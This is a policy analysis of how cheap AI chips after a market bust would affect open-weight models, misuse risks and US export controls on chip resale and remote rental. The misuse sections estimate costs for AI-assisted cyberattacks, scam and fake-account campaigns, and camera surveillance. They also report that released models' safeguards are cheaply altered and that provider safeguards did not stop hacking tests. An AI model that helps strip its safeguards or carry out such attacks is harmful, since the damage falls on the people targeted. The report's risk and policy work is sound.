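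Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they rely on investors who would have just lost money on AI. They can also sell access to their own models, but a glut of chips would make this harder. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a competitor with cheap chips and no training costs to recover could charge less than the developer. Hosting open models was already a large business in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day.

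Other open models depend on a parent company with a different main business. Alibaba sells cloud computing, Meta sells advertising and Nvidia sells chips. These companies can afford to keep going in a downturn, but they may decide that giving models away no longer helps them. Meta published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, was available only through Meta's own service, though the company said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models. Epoch thinks Alibaba has also been moving towards closed releases. Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. A glut would probably push companies that sell computing towards closed models, because they would need every paying customer they could get.

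Universities, charities and governments would gain the most, because their budgets depend less on the AI market. Donations like the GPU time used for the Marin training run are less secure, because a fall in Nvidia's share price would leave its chief executive's foundation with less to give. Many of the strongest developers of open models are Chinese, so American rules would keep them from using much of the cheap computing.

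### How far open models trail, and why

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model at the time was well ahead of both.

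The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills and about 7 months in a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly, both from autumn 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, and by as much as 14.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each period. They start one period with OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which an open model matched after 8.5 months. The next period began with models that could reliably carry out long tasks, such as writing software. In that period, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the time has roughly halved with each period.

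Test scores probably overstate how good open models are. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Closed developers also hold back finished models, so open models lag further behind what these companies have in private than behind what they sell. OpenAI, for example, completed GPT-4's training 218 days before it released the model.

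If computing alone set the lag, it would be much longer than four months. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to a figure Kumar and Manning cite. At 4.5-fold a year, tenfold growth takes about 18 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would be that far behind. The lag in Epoch's May figures was less than a quarter as long.

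Small developers could close the rest of the gap by finding better algorithms or by copying large developers. They sometimes find better algorithms, but Epoch doubts that they do so faster than large developers, which have more researchers and more chips for experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several competitors built their own reasoning models within months, some with much less computing power. But large developers copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish their models.

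Epoch considers distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, the most convincing explanation because it mainly helps the follower. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold. It may take little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

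Epoch still concludes that computing power is the largest single influence on which companies can compete at the frontier. This is consistent with open developers lagging the frontier only briefly, if they have had just enough computing power to turn copied methods and distilled answers into a new model. With much less, they could not use either.

Cheap chips would probably shorten the lag by a couple of months at most. Epoch points out that a developer who understood a competitor's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. In a glut, the developer could train faster by renting more chips for less time. Kimi K2.5's 4.1 million GPU-hours take 90 days on 1,900 H100s or 30 days on 5,700, and the total rent is the same if the larger cluster is as efficient.

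If the bust had also slowed the leaders, however, open developers would have fewer new models to learn from. A leader short of money would be unlikely to withhold its best model from paying customers, so open developers should still be able to distil the models that leaders did train.

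## What cheaper computing power would add to misuse

Cheap chips would help a malicious user only where the price of computing power had been holding them back. In most cyberattacks and text-based scams, the computing already costs little compared with what the attacker hopes to gain. The price matters more for surveillance, because the bill grows with the number of people watched. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials and laboratory skill, which a glut of chips would not supply.

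### Running a model in private, and for longer

A company that sells access to a closed model can look for abuse, block accounts and tighten its safeguards. A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up most of that control, because anyone can run a copy on an unmonitored machine. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the same point. One eight-chip H100 server can run a model with a trillion parameters, so 30 days of private use costs $14,400 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, $5,760 at $1.00 and $2,304 at $0.40. More people could afford that in a glut, though they would still have to rent from an owner who might ask who they were.

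It is unclear how many malicious users need a private server. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. People have also long been able to alter a released model's safeguards cheaply, so cheaper chips would make little difference to that.

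Cheap chips would also let a user run more copies of a model or keep each one working for longer. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, far more than testers usually allow, at an average cost of about $10. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. If rents fell from $2.50 to $1.00, the same money would buy 2.5 times as many tokens and add about 7 points. If they fell to $0.40, the gain would be about 14 points.

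AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. For the best models, that length rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget grows from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. On that curve, a fall in rents to $1.00 would multiply the length by about 1.8, and a fall to $0.40 by about 3.3. AISI had earlier found that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, so the two price cuts are worth roughly four and eight months of progress. Progress over the past year looks faster when AISI measures it at large budgets, which would make the price cuts worth fewer months. An attacker who couldn't pay for the extra tokens could get much the same gain by waiting for better models.

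Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Running a model for longer would therefore probably help a hacker much more than someone seeking advice on laboratory work.

### Cyberattacks

The models best at hacking are closed, so an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to use a weaker open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

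AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they had no active defenders. It warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

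Later evidence points to the longer end of the range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, gives that lag for GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

These differences in ability matter more than the cost of an attempt. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A 60% fall in chip rents would save a DeepSeek user at most 71 cents on that run. Longer tasks cost more because the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would take. Work that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens, but a billion tokens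 costs only $460 at GLM-5.2's price.

Better models have cut the cost of a successful attack about as much as a glut of chips would. In December 2026 AISI reported tests on a harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $429 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 61% saving is about the same as if chip rents fell from $2.50 to $1.00. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI sets the price of its models, so cheap chips would lower these bills only if it passed on the saving.

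AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and no human defenders were watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

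Price matters more in the research that comes before an attack. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack a version of the Firefox browser. Each successful attack took about $1,000 of computing, but only after they had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation. If the whole bill fell by 60%, the first success would cost about $40,000 and each later one $400. A criminal group with $50,000 could then afford a first success, which it could not at the old price. A more experienced group might need less research. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. In a glut, that sum would buy 2.5 times as much computing, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

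In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) points out that someone with a working attack on a browser still has to reach victims and profit from them. Lambert had argued that releasing a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would speed up existing risks without causing a step change. He largely kept to that view after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, but wrote that he was nervous about it.

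Attackers were already using AI during the chip shortage. AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Fraud and persuasion

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to hold a million written conversations with strangers, each using 20,000 tokens. On a busy H100 server at $2.50 per GPU-hour, this costs about $56,000, or 5.6 cents a conversation. If each victim loses $1,000, the fraudster recovers the computing cost with one victim in every 18,000 conversations. At $1.00 per GPU-hour, one in 45,000 would be enough, so cruder scams would be profitable. But fraudsters also pay for accounts, phone numbers and ways to move stolen money. If those cost 50 cents per conversation, the lower GPU price cuts the total cost by only 6%.

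Live fake video could be more sensitive to price. If generating a convincing voice and face took a whole H100, an hour of calls would cost $2.50, which may be more than a fraud ring pays a human caller in a poor country. At $1.00 or $0.40 an hour, the H100 could be cheaper than the caller, and the ring could run many more calls than it could find people to make.

Like text scams, political persuasion by text is cheap. A campaign with 10,000 fake accounts, each writing 20 posts of 200 tokens a day, would use 40 million tokens a day and cost about $41,000 a year at $2.50. A government that wants such a campaign can already afford it. Cheaper chips would not help with the harder part, which is keeping the accounts open and getting people to read and believe the posts.

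### Biological and chemical weapons

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

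Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most of all on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant across all participants. When Hong and colleagues combined the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

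The result is very uncertain because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial's heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about $4 to process on a busy server at $2.50 per GPU-hour. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain. Chemical weapons, which the trial did not cover, present similar obstacles because governments control many of the materials and handling them is dangerous.

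Newer models could help more than those in the trial. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks. If beginners learn to use these abilities, the danger will come from better models, and a chip shortage would not deter a user who pays $4 for advice. A skilled group with its own laboratory might use far more computing, but it would probably still spend most of its money on staff and equipment.

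### Surveillance

Computing costs matter more for surveillance because the watcher pays for every hour of every feed. Suppose one H100 can interpret 50 camera feeds at once, though the true number depends heavily on the model and the picture quality. Watching a million cameras would take 20,000 H100s running all year, or 175 million GPU-hours. That would cost $438 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $175 million at $1.00, which many more governments could afford. A company with 100 cameras would need two H100s, and its yearly bill would fall from about $44,000 to $18,000.

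Having a model interpret what people are doing, or listen to their calls and summarise them, is expensive. Simple recognition of faces and number plates takes much less computing, so its price has little further to fall. Until now, governments have needed large numbers of staff to do this interpreting and listening, so they have had to choose whom to watch.

Access to camera feeds and phone calls is the main remaining limit. A government that already owns the cameras or can order phone companies to hand over calls would gain most, while a private snooper with cheap chips would still lack that access. A glut would not make laws against such monitoring less effective. It might last only two to five years, after which a government that had relied on cheap rentals would face a much higher bill.

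### Which harms respond to price

The table assumes that providers pass on the whole fall in rents, so it overstates the saving when their prices also cover profit, staff or other costs.

| Example | At $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 | Likely effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the heaviest AI user in the laboratory trial | $3.90 | $1.60 | $0.60 | Almost none: skill and materials are the limits |
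| One long attempt on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 | $46 | $18 | $7 | Small: the model's ability matters more |
| Research before the first successful Firefox attack | $100,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 | Moderate: smaller groups could afford it |
| A million scam conversations in text | $56,000 | $22,000 | $9,000 | Small, though live video could respond more |
| Posts from 10,000 fake accounts for a year | $41,000 | $16,000 | $6,500 | Small: reaching an audience is harder |
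| Interpreting a million camera feeds for a year | $438 million | $175 million | $70 million | Large for governments that have the feeds |

### Defenders and monitored services

Defenders would get cheap computing power too, and they may have more use for it than attackers. A security team has to watch its network every day, so its costs grow with the amount of data, as they do in surveillance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for judging attacking and defending agents at a cost limit instead of by their best performance on an unlimited budget. A company that ran a billion tokens of security records a day through a model at GLM-5.2's advertised price would pay about $168,000 a year. At $1.00 per GPU-hour that might fall to $67,000, while an attacker would save $28 on one attempt.

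Defenders can also use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

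But someone has to fix each flaw and install the fix, and cheap chips don't provide the staff. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they can't protect. Many will struggle to do either. Defenders could also lose some of their head start. If cheap training shortened open models' lag by two months, about the most that seems likely, a lead of four to seven months would shrink to two to five.

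Monitored services would also get cheaper, giving users less reason to run a model themselves. But a glut would cut the extra cost of running a model privately from about $53 to $21 per million tokens for a server that is busy 5% of the time, so a determined user could more easily afford it. Most people would still choose the cheaper hosted service, where a provider could notice abuse if it looked for it.

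## Export controls when chips are resold or rented out by distressed owners

American export controls still apply to an AI chip after its first owner sells it or goes bankrupt. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can require a licence to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so distressed owners abroad must check their tenants as well as their buyers.

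### What a trustee, lender or auctioneer must check

BIS decides which chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is above that at about 5,000, while the V100 is below it at about 2,000. A chip's age and price make no difference, so a lender who sells used A100s at $5,800 each must make the same checks as a dealer in new chips.

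A judge's approval of a bankruptcy sale does not replace an export licence, and the automatic stay on creditors doesn't stop the government from enforcing export controls. The seller needs no export licence if the buyer will run the chips in the United States. But a seller who knows the buyer will send them abroad can break the rules, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability that this will happen as knowledge.

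If the chips are going abroad, the seller has to find out who owns the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located, so a sale to a Beijing company's Singaporean subsidiary needs a licence.

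The seller must also check BIS's lists of restricted companies. A rule from September 2025 would extend those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Federal Prisoner Denied Export Rights From Texas Jail Cell* reports a further suspension until 10 January 2027. An auction that opened in December 2026 could close under stricter ownership rules than those in force when it opened.

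The regulations also forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance or store an item that they know was exported illegally, so a lender could break the law by selling servers that its borrower had obtained unlawfully. BIS guidance from 2026 says that bona fide data-centre operators need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing such chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). However, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS doesn't define a bona fide operator. A working neocloud presumably qualifies, but a bank that has just seized its servers might not, and would be wise to ask BIS before selling them.

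A trustee can't sell an export licence along with the chips, because the holder needs BIS's written approval to pass it to another company.

Foreign buyers of a whole American neocloud face a separate security review by CFIUS, the committee that held up the sale of Global Crossing. CFIUS can examine any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business, in or out of bankruptcy. The review can take 45 days, an investigation another 45 and the president's decision 15 more. Many bankruptcy auctions take less than those 105 days, so a seller in a hurry has a reason to prefer an American bidder. A foreign bank can normally lend to a neocloud without a review, but may need one before it takes control after a default. Buying pallets of servers doesn't normally count as buying a business, so export controls are the main safeguard for those sales.

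### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could rent time on them in other countries, which is known as remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as this business grew. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ended.

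The rule uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "AI". The new term doesn't limit the rule to more powerful systems, and an ordinary H100 counts as an SI chip.

Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million units of TPP. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review converted the threshold into quantities of hardware, and the A100 row below applies the same formula.

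| Chip or system | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2.6 million | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3.9 million | 4 |

BIS adds up the access of all companies from listed countries at one data centre. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. BIS also combines sites that share work over a network, so an owner can't get under the threshold by splitting one pool of chips between two buildings.

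The threshold limits how many chips these customers can use at once, but not how long they can use them. A data centre could keep 757 H100s running for a Chinese developer all year without a licence. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about seven and a half months. The threshold is still lower than earlier ones. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

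Exporters are now responsible for obtaining a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide these checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. A neocloud that has laid off its compliance staff might therefore struggle to buy chips even if its customers are legitimate. The rule also covers renting chips to a company from a permitted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company.

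New owners take on these duties with the chips. A foreign data centre that later starts to provide more than the permitted amount needs a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original export. A lender that takes over a data centre in Japan is not excused because the previous owner never mentioned its Chinese tenants. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that anyone who sells covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement and keep a record of doing so.

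Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to companies from listed countries have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts access used only for systems that recommend products, services or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. It doesn't exempt systems that generate text, images or other new content.

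Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips' intended use. BIS sees a higher risk in these five countries that chips will be diverted to users or places the rules exclude. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but other law firms' summaries mention only the five. BIS can add more countries.

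Recipients are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. If a Malaysian neocloud failed, Microsoft could buy its chips and run them in Malaysia without a licence. A Malaysian university or a Singaporean cloud company would have to apply for one, and BIS decides case by case and might not do so before an auction closes. The rule therefore gives large American companies an advantage over the local buyers most likely to spread the chips.

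BIS also used the rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with limits that varied by country, and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Without that rule, a bankrupt neocloud can sell used H100s to buyers in most of Europe without needing a licence for the destination, though the rules on ownership and use still apply.

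### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

The law behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip by the hour sends none of these to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have explicitly given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

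BIS answers that it is regulating the chip's use. In its reading, a data centre makes a "transfer" when it switches a chip from a permitted use to a forbidden one, even if the chip stays in its rack. The argument is strongest against a seller who knows at the time of sale what the chips are for, because export rules have long covered that. It is weaker against an operator that has had its chips for two years and keeps serving the same customer, because the chips' use hasn't changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which prohibition such an operator would break by missing the February deadline. BIS instead threatens "future export restrictions", which could deter any company that needs to buy more chips.

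BIS also says existing rules already covered much of this rental. The 2023 controls apply to chips exported "for" a company from a listed country, and BIS now reads that as including a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS is inviting companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review is more critical, and accuses BIS of presenting a new position as if it had always applied.

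The rule's claim about the past may be its most troublesome part for a lender. Suppose a bank takes over a Malaysian data centre that has rented most of its chips to one Chinese company since 2024. If BIS is right, someone may have exported those chips illegally, and the bank could be at risk when it sells them; otherwise, they are ordinary collateral. Buyers will want a discount until someone settles the question.

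An early court ruling is unlikely because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the act also let BIS issue the rule without seeking comments first. Politics may matter more than the courts. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

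### Diversion cases and estimates of smuggling

The American cases of 2025 and 2026 show that diversion of chips was already large while they were scarce. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. The two had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and the authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

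A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over 400 A100s that reached China. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten servers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Charges are allegations, and only the Texas case had produced guilty pleas when prosecutors announced it.

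American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips and selling remote access to Chinese companies. Johnson cites reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. No court has found this to be true. Whether the remote access was illegal would depend partly on how BIS interprets the 2023 controls.

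Estimates of total smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, the Texas case involved about 5,300 chips, under 4% of the think tank's median for 2024. Either prosecutors catch only a small part of the trade or the median is much too high, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

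### How a glut would strain the controls

A glut would put more sellers on the market, many of them new to exporting. Nvidia sells to a limited number of large customers and employs specialists to check them. A liquidator selling a failed neocloud's servers may never have classified a chip for export. If checking a foreign buyer's ownership and plans costs $10,000, that is less than 1% of the price of 64 H100s at $18,500 each, but about 3% at $5,000 each. At the lower price, a dealer on thin margins has more reason to skip the check.

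Lower prices outside China would also make smuggling more profitable, as long as the controls kept chips scarce in China. If an H100 sold for $30,000 there, a smuggler who paid $18,500 for it elsewhere would have $11,500 for costs and profit. If a glut cut the purchase price to $10,000, that margin would rise to $20,000. Prices in China would fall too, but only once many chips were getting through.

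Fines deter a failing company less than a healthy one. BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the price of an H100 fell from $18,500 to $5,000, the maximum penalty for illegally selling 10,000 of them would fall from $370 million to $100 million. In a liquidation, fines usually rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors, so the government might collect nothing. Individuals can still go to prison for up to 20 years, which gives a trustee or a lender's sales agent a strong reason to be careful whatever the chips are worth.

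Chip companies would push harder for permission to export. They have succeeded before. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of the H200 and similar chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. An exporter must show, among other things, that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, which would be easy in a glut. But the rule also limits shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity of the same product shipped to American customers. If American orders collapsed, that limit would tighten just when Nvidia had the most chips to sell, giving the company a strong reason to ask for a higher one.

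### Why the controls might hold up better than that

Officials could police some distressed sales without much difficulty. Banks and investment firms hold the large chip-backed loans, and they have lawyers as well as reputations and other business to protect. A bankruptcy court also publishes the terms of a sale and the buyer's name, and BIS can object before the judge approves it. Officials would see less of small lenders' quick private sales, which would often include the eight-chip servers that are easiest to ship.

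Even a leaky resale market might add fairly little to chip smuggling. If a bust put a million used H100s up for sale and 5% of them reached China illegally, that would be 50,000 chips, about a third of the think tank's median estimate for 2024. The million and the 5% are guesses, but they suggest that resale would mostly increase an existing flow rather than start a new one.

Before November 2026, rental was probably a larger source of computing power for Chinese companies than smuggling, because they could rent the same computing power without owning a smuggled chip, and apparently without breaking the law. The financial figures support this only loosely. Asia-Pacific data-centre companies borrowed $49 billion, often against contracts with Chinese customers, while 140,000 smuggled chips at $30,000 each come to $4.2 billion.

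If BIS can enforce the new rule, it would cut the channel that a glut would otherwise widen most. But distressed owners would be more tempted to break it. Suppose a foreign neocloud has 2,000 H100s and Chinese tenants who would pay $2.50 per GPU-hour for all of them, while other customers pay only $1.00. To stay under the threshold without a licence, it can rent at most 757 chips to the Chinese tenants and must rent the other 1,243 at the lower price. Complying would reduce its revenue by about $16 million a year, which could make it miss its interest payments.

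The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, where most stranded chips would probably be. National Law Review concludes that it doesn't cover computing power rented from them, because the chips have not left the country. A Chinese company shut out of data centres in Malaysia could try to rent from a struggling American neocloud instead, and this particular rule would not stop it.

China's own chips limit how much diverted chips matter. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's speed on paper, and Beijing has urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A Chinese company inside China has little reason to worry about breaking them, though. A few tens of thousands of used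 H100s would add less as China makes more good chips, but each diverted chip is worth more while Chinese factories can't meet demand.

### Location checks and registers of owners

One proposal would let officials follow chips after the first sale by checking roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip's secret key can answer, and times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A late answer doesn't establish where the chip is, because a slow network delays replies from nearby chips too. The method also fails if someone copies the key.

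In May 2025 American senators introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks in exported chips. Nvidia has since built location software that customers can choose to install. In a bust, a requirement would be more useful than optional software, which smugglers would not install. But location checks don't show who is using a chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rented all its H100s to a forbidden customer would still pass.

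Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register that would record each AI chip's owner and every later sale. Lenders might welcome one because, like aircraft registers, it would help them prove what they own. The monthly reports on sales to American companies in the five countries are a small step towards such a register. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. That list doesn't include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that 800 H100s went to Thailand but could not recognise one of them at a later auction.

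A bankruptcy would be a convenient time to register chips, because the company must already list its property for the court. Older chips are harder to include in a location-tracking scheme. Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features than the H100, but H100 servers are the most likely to be dispersed in a liquidation.

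## Customer checks at clouds, resale marketplaces and decentralised networks

A register of AI chips would show officials who owns an H100, but not who is using it. The company that rents out the chip is more likely to know, and a know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require it to verify its customers' identities before serving them, as banks must. This could help officials find the few customers who rent enough connected chips to train a large model. It would do much less about someone who rents a single server to run an existing model, and a glut would make such rentals cheaper.

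### What a KYC duty would require

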